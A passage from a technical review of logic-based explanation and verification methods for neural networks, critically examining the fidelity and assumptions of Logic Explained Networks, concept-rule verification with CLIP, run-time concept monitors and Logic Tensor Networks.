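| Intensive care | 88.4 / 71.8 / 15.8 | 75.6 / 70.3 / 39.5 | 79.1 / 66.9 / 3.5 |
| Democracy | 94.7 / 88.2 / 9.1 | 96.4 / 90.2 / 18.4 | 90.9 / 89.9 / 3.1 |
| Even digits | 99.8 / 99.7 / 80.5 | 99.9 / 99.7 / 73.3 | 99.6 / 99.6 / 50.0 |
| Birds | 95.2 / 93.7 / 14.7 | 89.3 / 88.0 / 60.6 | 99.9 / 95.2 / 3.7 |

The ψ network, the most heavily restricted design, did much worse, with fidelity between 51.6% and 77.3%.

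Fidelity on held-out data is a fair test of joining conjunctions by "or", because the data includes inputs from every class. If a conjunction from one heron is also true of many gulls, the formula gives the wrong output for the gulls and its fidelity falls. On most of the tasks, fidelity is fairly high. On the intensive-care data, the entropy-based network's short formula gives a different output from the network for about one patient in five. The μ network's formula is more than four times as long and still differs from its network for about one in nine. Neither paper separates the possible causes, which include rounding, omitted concepts, discarded conjunctions and combinations missing from the training data.

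Ciravegna and colleagues warn that a conjunction from a ReLU network may not apply to the rest of the class, since it uses only the concepts that mattered for one input. One that they print for the black-footed albatross requires medium size, a bill that is neither all-purpose in shape nor black, and wings that are not multicoloured, which could easily describe other birds. The corresponding μ network rule has ten conditions, including a hooked seabird bill. On the bird data, the ReLU network's formulas have lower fidelity than the μ network's (89.3% against 95.2%), which fits this concern, but on the democracy data they have higher fidelity.

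The near-perfect results also depend on the data. Each digit image shows one of only ten digits, so the useful part of the truth table has ten rows, and the training set contains each of them many times. For the birds, the researchers cleaned up noisy annotations by keeping an attribute only if at least half of the images of the same species had it, which makes birds of the same species more alike in the data than in the photographs. The test inputs are held-out parts of the same datasets, although Barbiero and colleagues title their fidelity table "out-of-distribution".

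In most of these experiments, the network that makes the predictions also produces the formula. To explain another network, a Logic Explained Network must first learn to imitate it. When Ciravegna and colleagues tried this on the intensive-care data, the μ network reproduced 79.4% of the other network's predictions. Even a formula that described the μ network perfectly could therefore be wrong about the original network for about one patient in five.

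Decision trees avoid this problem because their rules are the model, which makes their fidelity 100% by definition. But on the intensive-care data, a tree needed 66.6 terms to reach a rule accuracy of 69.2%, while the entropy-based network reached 66.9% with 3.5 terms. It seems reasonable to accept some loss of fidelity for a formula that a doctor can read, provided the doctor is also told how faithful the formula is to the network.

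### Deep Concept Reasoner: a new rule for each input

A Logic Explained Network predicts from concept scores alone, which can discard useful information. A network might recognise a bird more reliably if it had more information about the bill than a score of 0.8 for "hooked". *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives each concept both a score and an embedding, a list of numbers that have no individual meaning but can hold more detail. Its Deep Concept Reasoner uses the embeddings to build a rule for each input and the scores to evaluate that rule.

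For every class, one small network determines whether each concept is relevant, and another determines whether the rule should contain the concept or its negation. In the paper's example, an object is soft, yellow and not round. For the class "banana", the networks mark softness as irrelevant and produce the rule "yellow and not round". The object meets both conditions, so the output is "banana". When the scores lie between 0 and 1, the truth value of a conjunction is the lowest truth value among its parts. If "yellow" has a score of 0.8 and "round" a score of 0.1, "not round" has a truth value of 0.9 and the output for "banana" is 0.8.

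This local explanation is exact in a way that an anchor isn't, because the rule produces the output. The extra information also improved results over interpretable models that used only concept scores, by up to about 25% on the hardest tasks. One of these tasks was classifying celebrity photographs, where the test concepts differed from the training concepts and the models that used only scores did little better than chance.

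To get a global explanation, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules the model produced for the training data, round them to true or false, and join them with "or". When the task is adding two handwritten digits, one resulting rule is that the sum is 17 if the digits are 9 and 8, or 8 and 9. On this task and two others with known rules, the rounded rules they print gave a different label from the original graded rules at most 0.02% of the time.

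However, the joined formula loses the step that decides which rule to use. In an invented example, the model produces the rule "yellow" for one banana, because something in that banana's embedding makes its shape irrelevant. For a lemon, which we count as round, it produces the rule "yellow and not round" for the class "banana". The lemon fails this rule, so the model doesn't label it "banana", but the joined formula does because the lemon is yellow. The risk is greatest where the embeddings contribute the most, because the model then relies on details that the concept scores omit. The three tasks with low error rates are an easy test, since their rules are short and exact. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that global rules may not match the model's exact reasoning.

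### Which objects are enough in one photograph

*Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) presents a method for explaining image networks that were not designed to be interpretable. The method needs only the network's scores and an outline of each object in the image. Human annotators supplied the outlines in the experiments, but a segmentation model could also supply them.

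Let $f_y(x)$ be the network's score for class $y$ on photograph $x$. Choose a set $S$ of objects in the photograph, blur everything else and call the result $x_S$. The set is sufficient if

$$f_y(x_S) \geq 0.95 \, f_y(x)$$

and it is minimal if no smaller set of objects within it also passes. One photograph can have several minimal sets. Joined with "or", they form its local explanation, such as "bed and wall, or bed and lamp". Since every condition requires an object to be present and none requires one to be absent, the formula is called monotone.

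"Sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than in the dolphin example, where the other features could take any value. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli test only one alternative for the rest of the photograph, a blurred version of it. They also check only the score of class $y$, so a set can pass even if the blurring raises another class's score above that of $y$. The 95% is a share of one image's score, not a precision as in Anchors.

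Testing every set of objects would take too long, because a picture with 20 objects has about a million of them. Vasu and colleagues instead use a beam search that starts from a completely blurred picture and adds one object at a time. Suppose a bedroom picture scores 10, so a set needs 9.5 to pass. Alone, the bed scores 9.0, the wall 6.0, the floor 5.0 and the lamp 3.0. None of them passes, so the search keeps the best three (the beam width in the experiments) and tries adding each remaining object to them. Bed and wall together score 9.6, and bed and lamp score 9.5, so the search sets both pairs aside as successful and extends the best three of the pairs that failed. In this example, every larger set that passes contains one of the two successful pairs, so the final step removes it as redundant. The search can miss a set whose objects all score poorly until they appear together, because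 it may discard those objects too early.

The search provably finds all minimal sets if the beam is wide enough and adding an object never lowers the score (the monotonicity assumption). Vasu and colleagues say that scores "typically" behave this way, which is plausible because more evidence of a bedroom should make the network more confident. But their own measurements contain exceptions. When they kept only one sufficient set of objects, the average score of a vision transformer on indoor and outdoor scenes was 1.029 times its score on the full photograph, which would be impossible if adding objects never lowered the score. They explain that removing an object typical of another class can raise the score.

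The assumption matters even more when a local explanation becomes a class rule, because the rule is applied to new photographs, which are not blurred. A bed may be enough for "bedroom" when everything else is blurred, but not in a photograph of a furniture shop with thirty sofas. The rule "if the image shows a bed, the output is 'bedroom'" holds only if a bed is enough whatever else is in the picture.

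### Covering the images of a class

For a global explanation, Vasu and colleagues compute the minimal sets for every image that the network assigns to a class, then look for a small selection of these sets that includes at least one for each image. Finding the smallest such selection is a set cover problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method, so they use a greedy one. It repeatedly picks the set that explains the most remaining images, until none are left. If the smallest possible selection for $N$ images has $m$ sets, the greedy selection has at most about $m \ln N$.

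The part of the formula for "bedroom" in which each set explains at least 3% of the images is:

| Objects | Share of bedroom images |
|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
| wall and bed | 25% |
| wall and background | 7% |
| wall and sofa | 5% |
| wall | 4% |
| wall, floor and bed | 3% |

In ordinary logic, "bed, or wall and bed" means the same as "bed", so the second line would be redundant. Vasu and colleagues keep it because the bed alone did not retain 95% of the score in those images. This makes the table informative about individual photographs but awkward as a class rule. If a bed were enough for the network's output, it would be hard to explain why 25% of the images also needed a wall. The fifth line is even more awkward, because as a class rule it would be "if the image shows a wall, the output is 'bedroom'", which can hardly be true of a network that also recognises living rooms and dining rooms.

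The formula makes more sense as the converse of a class rule, read from the network's label to the formula. By construction, every image that the network labels "bedroom" in the set used to build the formula satisfies at least one of its lines. On held-out images, the formulas for "bedroom" and "street" account for about 85% of the network's decisions for those classes with only 20 clauses. This "coverage" is a share of one class's images rather than of all inputs, so it doesn't show whether the formula also fits other classes. For example, a formula consisting of the single word "wall" might cover nearly every bedroom but also fit other kinds of rooms.

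Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that covering formulas may be too general, since one combination of objects may cover images of different classes. This qualifies the claim in their abstract that satisfying the formula guarantees a high score for the class. The search establishes a high score only on the images from which a combination came, with everything else blurred.

### An ordered list for several classes

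Their remedy is an explanation list, which covers all the classes together. Each line pairs a set of objects with a class, and the first line that matches an image determines its class. The order of the lines can therefore resolve some conflicts. For example, if "wall and bed → bedroom" comes before "wall → living room", an image with a wall and a bed is classified as a bedroom.

To build the list, the algorithm counts the remaining images that each minimal set explains, grouped by the class the network gave them. It chooses the set with the fewest images outside its most common class and breaks ties in favour of the set that explains the most images. Then it removes those images and repeats. A last line assigns everything else to the most common class overall. If some list of these sets reproduces the network's labels on the data without error, the algorithm will find such a list.

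As the algorithm is written, however, an image counts for or against a set only if the set is one of the image's own minimal explanations. A kitchen with a wall doesn't count against "wall → bedroom" unless the wall alone was enough for the network to recognise the kitchen. The counts can therefore miss counterexamples, so the real test is how the finished list performs on held-out images.

Vasu and colleagues ran that test on two datasets, with an older convolutional network (VGG-19) and a vision transformer (ViT-B). ADE20K contains scenes with annotated objects, and they used its ten largest classes. Pascal-Parts contains objects with annotated parts. The second column below gives the share of validation images on which the list agrees with the network. The other two columns give the average score as a fraction of the original, first with only one sufficient set visible and then with all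 objects from the sufficient sets removed.

| | List agrees with network | Score with one set kept | Score with the sets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, VGG-19 | 73.5% | 0.992 | 0.113 |
| ADE20K, ViT-B | 75.7% | 1.029 | 0.314 |
| Pascal-Parts, VGG-19 | 50.3% | 0.961 | 0.219 |
| Pascal-Parts, ViT-B | 53.5% | 0.955 | 0.339 |

The paper calls the two score ratios fidelity, but they don't measure how often a rule agrees with the network. They support the local explanations, because the score stays high when only the chosen objects are kept and drops sharply when they are removed. The ratios near 1 are to be expected, since the method selects sets that retain at least 0.95 of the score. The transformer keeps about a third of its score without the objects, which Vasu and colleagues take as a sign that the formula only partly captures its decisions.

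The agreement figures are the best evidence on the step from single images to a general rule, and they are modest. The list gives a different class from the network for about a quarter of the scenes and nearly half of the Pascal-Parts images. Vasu and colleagues argue that 75.7% amounts to about 85% of the network's behaviour, since the network is only about 90% accurate. But they define the figure as agreement with the network's own decisions, so the list should reproduce the network's mistakes too. The adjustment would make sense if they had compared the list with the true labels. The paper also doesn't report how often the last line alone would agree with the network, so it is hard to judge how much the other lines add.

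### Does "enough here" mean "enough everywhere"?

Combining local explanations can produce a false class rule, even if every local explanation is correct. A synthetic dataset from *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) shows why. The paper studies graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes connected by links. The dataset consists of 1,000 random graphs, to which small patterns (a house, a grid or a wheel) may be attached. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the patterns, and to class 0 if it has none, one or all three. A network that has learned this perfectly assigns class 0 to a graph with only a house. Adding a grid changes the output to class 1, and then adding a wheel changes it back. "House and grid" is therefore a good explanation for many graphs in class 1, but the rule "if there is a house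 and a grid, the output is class 1" is false. It needs the extra condition "and no wheel", which a formula without negations can't express.

Azzolin and colleagues therefore learn how to combine the local explanations rather than simply joining them with "or". They use an existing method to find the important part of each graph, and group similar parts into concepts. Then they train an entropy-based Logic Explained Network to predict the original network's output from the concepts present in a graph. The concepts come from the local explanations, but the way they are combined is learned from graphs of both classes, and the formulas can contain negations. On test data, the formulas were 98% accurate on the synthetic graphs, 83% on molecules that may cause mutations and 84% on a hospital contact network where the task was to tell doctors from nurses. These figures compare the formulas with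 the true labels, so they include the original network's errors as well as those of the formulas.

Methods that build their formulas from all classes, or test them on all classes, check whether an explanation from one class also fits another. Fidelity is between 76% and 99.9% for Logic Explained Networks other than the ψ design, while agreement is between 50% and 76% for the explanation lists of Vasu and colleagues. This difference does not by itself show that Logic Explained Networks generalise better from single inputs, because their networks receive only the concepts as input and are trained to use few of them. VGG-19 and ViT-B receive every pixel and may respond to textures, lighting or the arrangement of furniture, which the list cannot describe. Part of the disagreement probably comes from these missing concepts, and part from combinations that are sufficient in one image but not in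 another.

Vasu and colleagues report the coverage of their covering formulas but not their precision. Measuring the precision of each clause on unblurred annotated images from all classes would show whether "bed" is a usable rule and "wall" is not. This test requires no new annotations and only one run of the network per image.

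## Con_spec: rules over visual concepts, tested on regions instead of images

A formula that holds on every photograph tested may still fail on new ones. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) tried to prove rules for whole regions of an image network's internal activations. They wrote the rules in Con_spec, a small logical language whose vocabulary consists of visual concepts such as wheels and ears.

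Con_spec has two basic statements about an image x. "wheels > ears" is true if the concept "wheels" is stronger in x than the concept "ears". "predict(truck)" is true if the network's output for x is "truck". Users can combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not". Comparing two concepts avoids having to decide how strong "wheels" must be before an image counts as having wheels. The language defines "x has wheels" by requiring "wheels" to be stronger than every other concept on the list. Taken literally, this would prevent any image from having both wheels and a metallic surface, because they can't both be the strongest. A rule about metallic things with wheels would then be true by default. In practice, Mangal and colleagues compare a concept only with those that are irrelevant to the image, which removes the problem.

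One of the paper's example rules is a class rule, which says that if an image has wheels and a metallic surface but no ears, the output is "truck" or "car". Another is a converse, which says that if the output is "truck", wheels are stronger than ears. The experiments focus on converses, which the paper describes as formal explanations because a network that satisfies them predicts "truck" for the "right" reasons. This seems a little strong, since wheels could be stronger than ears whenever the output is "truck" even in a network that recognises trucks by the road beneath them.

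A rule is true or false relative to three things: the network $f$, the set of inputs $B$ (Mangal and colleagues call it the scope) and a concept map $rep$, which gives the strength of each concept in each input. For a rule $e$,

$$(f, rep, B) \models e \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \forall x \in B.\ e \text{ is true of } x$$

$B$ may be a test set, a region or the whole input space, and the "every" is strict.

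### From captions to concept strengths

The concept map relies on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers. Training makes the embedding of an image similar to that of its caption. To represent the concept "metallic" without annotating images, Mangal and colleagues insert the word into about 70 caption templates, such as "a photo containing a metallic object", and average the text embeddings. The strength of "metallic" in an image is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and this average, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

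So far, the numbers describe only CLIP, and the rules are about another network, a ResNet18 that sorts images into ten classes. ResNet18 consists of an encoder, which turns an image into 512 activations, and a head, a single linear layer that computes the class scores from those activations. An affine map (multiplication by a matrix and addition of a constant) translates ResNet18's activations $w$ into an estimate of CLIP's embedding of the same image:

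$$r(w) = Mw + d$$

Mangal and colleagues chose $M$ and $d$ to minimise the squared error on the training images. The strength of a concept in ResNet18 is the cosine similarity between $r(w)$ and the concept's average caption embedding. The class and the concept strengths therefore depend on the same 512 activations, so a proof doesn't need to cover the layers that produced them. Using CLIP's image encoder directly would have required reasoning about two large encoders at once.

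The map has an R² of 0.786 on test images, so it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. Mangal and colleagues consider this good, but R² doesn't show whether the unexplained variation affects the comparison of wheels with ears.

Mangal and colleagues also show two photographs on which the spaces disagree. In one, ResNet18 labels a plane "ship". CLIP, used as a classifier by choosing the class whose captions fit best, labels the photograph itself "plane" but ResNet18's translated activations "ship". In the other, ResNet18 labels a ship "frog", and CLIP labels the photograph "ship" but the translated activations "frog". They conclude that the map is not faithful, since a faithful map would reproduce CLIP's embedding of every image. But if ResNet18's encoder represents a plane as something like a ship, a good translation of its activations should also resemble a ship.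 The error that R² measures therefore includes real differences between the networks as well as translation mistakes.

### Counting on RIVAL10

RIVAL10 contains about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, each with human annotations for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall), which leaves twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 6 × 12 = 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks, such as "wheels > wings" and "metallic > tail". Frogs have only one relevant attribute, "wet", so they have 17 comparisons. The total for all ten classes is 522.

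The first check measures each comparison's satisfaction rate, which is the share of a class's test photographs on which the comparison holds. With an ideal concept map, the rate should be 100%. Mangal and colleagues present the rates as coloured grids, one for each class, and describe them as "consistently high" for trucks except where the comparison involves text. CLIP's own embeddings and the translated activations gave similar results. The same group's follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* by Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), names "metallic > tail" as another exception.

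Before attempting any proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only the comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images, which gives a better idea of how high the rates are. When CLIP itself was the classifier, they worked with 37 of the 72 comparisons for trucks and 32 of the 45 for cars. Only twelve of the truck comparisons involve text, so if they used every comparison that passed, at least 23 that don't involve text failed on 5% or more of the truck photographs.

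The count groups photographs by their true class, not by the network's output, so it tests the concept map more than the rule "if the output is 'truck', wheels are stronger than wings". The difference is small because the network classifies 96.73% of the test images correctly, but it matters for the mistakes, which someone would most want to catch with the rule.

### Searching a box for the worst violation

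The second check covers a region. Mangal and colleagues prove that a rule holds for the network on a set of images exactly if it holds for the head on the encodings of those images. They then draw a box in the space of activations, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 512 numbers, and ask a solver for a point in the box that breaks the rule. For "if the output is 'truck', wheels are stronger than ears", the point must satisfy four conditions:

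1. Every activation lies within its limits: $l_i \leq w_i \leq u_i$.
2. The head gives "truck" at least as high a score as each of the nine other classes.
3. The translated embedding is $z = Mw + d$.
4. Ears are stronger than wheels by a margin $\varepsilon$: $\; z \cdot \hat{q}_{\text{ears}} \geq z \cdot \hat{q}_{\text{wheels}} + \varepsilon$.

Here $\hat{q}$ is a concept's average caption embedding, scaled to length 1. The condition omits cosine similarity's division by the length of $z$, because that length is the same on both sides and doesn't affect which concept is stronger. This keeps all four conditions linear, and the solver needs at most a few seconds per rule. It looks for the largest possible $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the solver has found a counterexample, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the worst violation. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, no point in the box breaks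 the rule.

Because the division by the length of $z$ is missing, $\varepsilon$ is a difference in cosines multiplied by that length. It can therefore be large because ears are much stronger than wheels or because the box allows very long vectors.

A rule can hold for every photograph and still fail in the box around their activations. As an invented example, take the rule that wheels score higher than ears whenever the output is "truck". Suppose the encoder has two activations instead of 512, and four truck photographs produce (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). Let the lead of wheels over ears be the sum of the activations minus 3.5, and the lead of "truck" over the next class be the sum minus 1. All four photographs have a sum of 5, so the output is "truck" and wheels lead by 1.5. The box runs from 1 to 4 in both directions, so it includes (1, 1), where the output is still "truck" but ears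 lead by 1.5. In a smaller box around only (2, 3) and (3, 2), the lead of wheels is smallest at (2, 2), where it is still 0.5, so the rule holds throughout that box.

Mangal and colleagues drew the box for each class in three ways:

- A1 uses the lowest and highest value of each activation among all images that the network assigns to the class.
- A2 does the same using only the images that the network assigns to the class correctly.
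- A3 splits the images of a class into groups with similar patterns of neuron activity and draws a box around each group, which gives 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

Violations were lower in A2 than in A1 for every rule, and lower still overall in A3. Among the truck rules in A1 and A2, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation, while "wheels > colored-eyes" had a large one. Different A3 boxes also seemed to satisfy different rules, which may mean the network recognises different kinds of truck in different ways. Only three boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, had zero violation for every rule. Each contained a single valid input, because the lower and upper limits were equal for all 512 activations, so proving a rule for such a box is the same as checking one image.

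Mangal and colleagues expected A2 to do better because a network should obey more of the rules when its answer is correct. The result is weak evidence for this, because the images that define A2 are a subset of those that define A1. The A2 box therefore lies inside the A1 box, and its worst violation can't be larger. The same would be true if the same number of images had been dropped at random. A fairer test would compare A2 with boxes drawn around random subsets of the same size.

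Mangal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with CLIP as the classifier. Each box extended a chosen number of standard deviations on either side of the class's average embedding. The solver found a counterexample to every rule in every box. The worst violations were around 0.3 when the box extended a quarter of a standard deviation and about 6 when it extended two. They conclude that a softer version of the comparison may be needed, which is close to the graded truth values of Logic Tensor Networks.

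### Why nobody can draw the right box

Mangal and colleagues decided against letting $B$ be the whole input space because most possible inputs are not meaningful images. Attempts to prove a rule over the whole space usually fail on noise, and such counterexamples don't help someone who wants to improve the network.

Ideally, they would have used the set of all inputs that could come from the same source as the data, such as all photographs of the ten classes that a camera might take. They point out that nobody knows how to describe this set mathematically in a way that is both sound (including nothing unrealistic) and complete (leaving out nothing realistic). A dataset is sound, apart from corrupted images, but far from complete, while the whole input space is complete but not sound. A box around observed activations is neither, because it includes combinations that no photograph produces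 and excludes any truck with an activation slightly outside the observed range. An exact description would probably require a formula for what trucks, cats and frogs look like, and people train image networks because they can't write such a formula.

The box also represents real images less well as the number of dimensions grows. A box with 512 dimensions has $2^{512}$ corners, more than $10^{154}$, while RIVAL10 has roughly 2,000 training images per class. Since all the conditions are linear, the solver can always find a worst violation at a corner of the allowed region, where several activations are at their limits at once. It therefore tends to pick points unlike any photograph. Mangal and colleagues checked what their CLIP boxes contained by generating pictures from the average embedding for "car". The pictures had recognisable features of cars, which is reassuring about the centre of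 the box but provides little evidence about its corners.

Working with activations has another drawback, which proofs over regions of the input space avoid. If the box contains the encodings of all the images in $B$, a proof for the box is also a proof for $B$. But a counterexample in the box may not give one in $B$, because it may be a list of activations that the encoder can't produce from any image, even noise.

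### Three causes of a violation

If the solver returns a point where the output is "truck" but ears are stronger than wheels, there are three possible explanations. The network may be wrong, giving the output "truck" for images in which its encoder has detected ears and no wheels. The concept map may be wrong, with the translation or the caption embedding missing wheels that the activations do represent. Or the point may be unrealistic, in which case the network and the map could both be right about every photograph. These problems call for retraining the network, replacing the concept map, or redrawing the box, respectively.

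Mangal and colleagues write that violations often came from noise in the box, meaning unrealistic points. This is hard to confirm for a particular violation because the solver returns activations, not a picture. One could measure how far the point is from the nearest observed image, or look for a real photograph that breaks the same rule. If such a photograph exists, the problem is in the network or the map rather than an unrealistic point.

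There is good reason to doubt the map. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for a concept on images of one class that showed the concept, images of the same class that didn't, and images of another class whose members never have it. CLIP often scored images without the concept higher than images with it, with failure rates of 40% to 50%. Its score for "wheels" may therefore depend partly on whether the image looks like something that usually has wheels.

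This finding also makes the satisfaction rates on RIVAL10 less informative. If "wheels" is strong in any picture that resembles a truck, "wheels > ears" will hold for nearly all trucks, including those whose wheels are hidden. The rule "if the output is 'truck', wheels are stronger than ears" would then mean little more than "if the output is 'truck', the picture looks more like a vehicle than an animal". RIVAL10's annotations would allow a stricter test, comparing the strength of "wheels" in trucks with visible wheels and in trucks with hidden ones.

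Hu and colleagues use CLIP to locate faults in ResNet18. They take an image that ResNet18 gets wrong and CLIP gets right, translate ResNet18's activations and have CLIP classify the result. If CLIP now gives the wrong class, they attribute the error to the encoder. If it still gives the right class, the activations contained enough information, so they attribute the error to the head. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP got 145 right. Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of those 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

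The plane that came out as a ship would count as an encoder error under this method, whereas in 2024 the group had used the same pattern as evidence that the map was unfaithful. Either reading is possible for a single image, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs assumes a good map. To test the method, they damaged the network by randomising some of its weights. When the randomised weights were in the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they were in the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. The method can therefore distinguish encoder errors from head errors when the damage is spread across the encoder or confined to the head. But when Hu and colleagues damaged only one late block of the encoder, it wrongly attributed most errors to the head (3,064, against 1,183 to the encoder).

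### Checking rules as images arrive

Mangal and colleagues had suggested checking rules at run time to avoid the problem of describing $B$. A monitor checks each input when it arrives, so $B$ contains only that input. Nobody has to say which other inputs are realistic, but the check proves nothing about the next image.

A monitor that applied the rules for the network's output would catch some errors and miss others. In one head error that Hu and colleagues describe, ResNet18 labels a ship "dog", although the image's translated activations still look like a ship. These activations should break rules for dogs such as "ears > metallic". But when the encoder makes a plane look like a ship, the concept strengths match the wrong label, and the rules for ships may all hold. Adversarial attacks, which change pixels slightly to cause a wrong output, mostly cause this second kind of error. For one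 strong attack, which reduced ResNet18's accuracy to zero, Hu and colleagues attributed 93% of the errors to the encoder. Most of the comparisons relevant to trucks held for the attacked images that ResNet18 labelled "truck".

Their monitor therefore uses all 18 × 18 = 324 ordered pairs of concepts, including those unrelated to the class. For each class, it stores one pattern of comparisons from correctly classified images and another from attacked or misclassified images that received the same label. Each pattern contains the comparisons that hold for at least 60% of its images. The monitor flags a new image whose comparisons overlap more with the faulty pattern than with the correct one, so a single broken rule no longer triggers a flag by itself.

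Hu and colleagues built the patterns from 75% of the test images and evaluated the monitor on the rest. The attacks in the table are standard methods for computing the pixel changes. The labels "largest change" and "total change" refer to the two ways of limiting the size of those changes.

| Faulty inputs | Faulty inputs flagged | Good inputs not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, limit on largest change | 67.8% | 79.2% |
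| FAB attack | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM attack | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD attack, limit on total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The low figure for the second PGD attack is not a serious failure, because ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those images correctly. The result for misclassifications, in the last row, is more of a problem. Hu and colleagues claim about 80% detection accuracy for both attacks and misclassifications. The average of the two columns is roughly that for most of the attacks, but it is 56% for misclassifications, and guessing would give 50%. The evaluation set had around 1,250 images, about 41 of them misclassified. At the rates in the last row, the monitor would flag about seven of these and about 59 correctly classified images, so about nine in ten alarms would be false.

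Within individual classes, the monitor flagged between 50% and 100% of misclassifications. These figures can't average to 16.3%, so the total must come from a different calculation or contain a mistake. The class figures are unreliable because each class had only a few misclassified images. For horses and similar animals, the monitor flagged half of the misclassifications, but also 92% of the images that ResNet18 had classified correctly.

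Hu and colleagues note that CLIP could do the monitoring itself, since it classifies 98.79% of the test images correctly. They prefer the stored patterns because CLIP is too slow for many run-time uses, while the affine map is a single linear layer. Either monitor would share CLIP's weaknesses, and CLIP's accuracy fell to 14.8% when they changed the brightness of the images.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies concept rules to events over time. It builds predicates from embeddings and combines them with temporal operators. One such rule is that a robot's gripper, once it holds an object, must not drop it before reaching the deposit box.

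### Erasing concepts from one image

Comparing wheels with ears doesn't show whether the output depends on either. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, from the same line of work, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) test this by removing concepts. They translate an image's activations into CLIP's space, set the strength of chosen concepts to zero, translate the result back and run it through the head. A set of concepts is sufficient if keeping it preserves the output whichever other concepts they erase. For one ship photograph, "harbour" alone was sufficient.

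This is the sufficient reason from the dolphin example, but with concepts as features and $B$ as the set of edited versions of one image. If ten concepts in a vocabulary of 300 are fixed, there are $2^{290}$ versions. To avoid testing them all, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes an output that was already right, much as Vasu and colleagues assumed that adding an object never lowers a score. Under this assumption, a single test with all but the ten fixed concepts erased is enough.

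They then checked the assumption by adding up to ten random concepts to sets that had passed the test. The output stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the network and group of images. The lowest figure, barely more than half, was for satellite images of rivers that a ResNet18 had labelled as annual crops, although Canizales and colleagues say the property holds for the great majority of versions near the one they tested. The river explanations show that the concepts were sufficient in one edited version of the image, but it remains a guess that they would be sufficient whatever else is erased. Minimal contrastive explanations, which list concepts whose removal changes the output, don't depend on the assumption, because one changed output is enough to prove them.

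Canizales and colleagues describe a group of images by counting how many share each explanation. In each of the four groups they discuss in detail, five or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image under at least one of the erasure methods. The most common explanations in one half of a group also tended to recur in the other half. But both halves contained images with the same output, such as correctly classified cars, so this doesn't test whether an explanation for cars also fits trucks.

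Some common explanations were odd, such as "fairy" and "coal" for CLIP's classification of satellite images as annual crops. CLIP may be responding to irrelevant features, or its embedding of "fairy" may resemble something in pictures of fields that has nothing to do with fairies. VGG19 had the most implausible explanations, and Canizales and colleagues suspect the translation into CLIP's space, which compresses 4,096 activations into 512. In one of their checks, translating VGG19's activations to CLIP's space and back reduced the measured strength of a concept from 0.99 to 0.44, compared with a drop from 0.77 to 0.65 for ResNet18. An implausible explanation of VGG19 may therefore come from a fault in the translation rather than in the network.

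## Logic Tensor Networks: a universal quantifier computed as an average

In Con_spec, a single point in a box can make a rule false. Logic Tensor Networks give each rule a truth value between 0 and 1, so a rule with a few exceptions can still be nearly true. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework for training networks on data and written rules together, then querying the trained network in the same logical language. As d'Avila Garcez and Lamb explain, the rules enter through the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), not through the network's architecture. Training therefore makes the rules truer but doesn't guarantee that any of them holds.

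### From network outputs to truth values

Every object in the framework is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph. A predicate such as "truck" is a network, or one output of a network, that turns the list into a truth value. If two statements have truth values $a$ and $b$, the usual operations for combining them are:

- not: $1 - a$
- and: $ab$
- or: $a + b - ab$
- if the first, then the second: $1 - a + ab$

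These operations agree with ordinary logic when the truth values are exactly 0 or 1, but not always when they are in between. If a network gives "x is a truck" a truth value of 0.5, the statement "if x is a truck, x is a truck" gets only 0.75. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) criticises much of the field for treating fuzzy logic, which covers all logics with graded truth, as just a smooth version of ordinary logic.

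The domain of quantification is a finite list of examples. It may be a whole dataset or, during training, a batch of perhaps 64 examples. If a statement has truth values $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ on these examples, "for every x" gets

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - a_i)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $1 - a_i$ is the error on example $i$, or how far its truth value falls short of 1. The formula takes a generalised mean of the errors and subtracts it from 1. The exponent $p$ is at least 1, and raising it gives large errors more weight. With $p = 1$ the result is the ordinary average of the truth values, and as $p$ grows the result approaches the lowest truth value.

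### Ninety-nine inputs and one exception

Suppose a rule has truth value 1 on 99 inputs and 0 on one. With $p = 2$, the mean of the squared errors is 1/100 and its square root is 0.1, so the rule's overall truth value is $1 - 0.1 = 0.90$. The table compares this value with those for other exponents and for a larger dataset with one exception.

| | 1 exception in 100 | 1 exception in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
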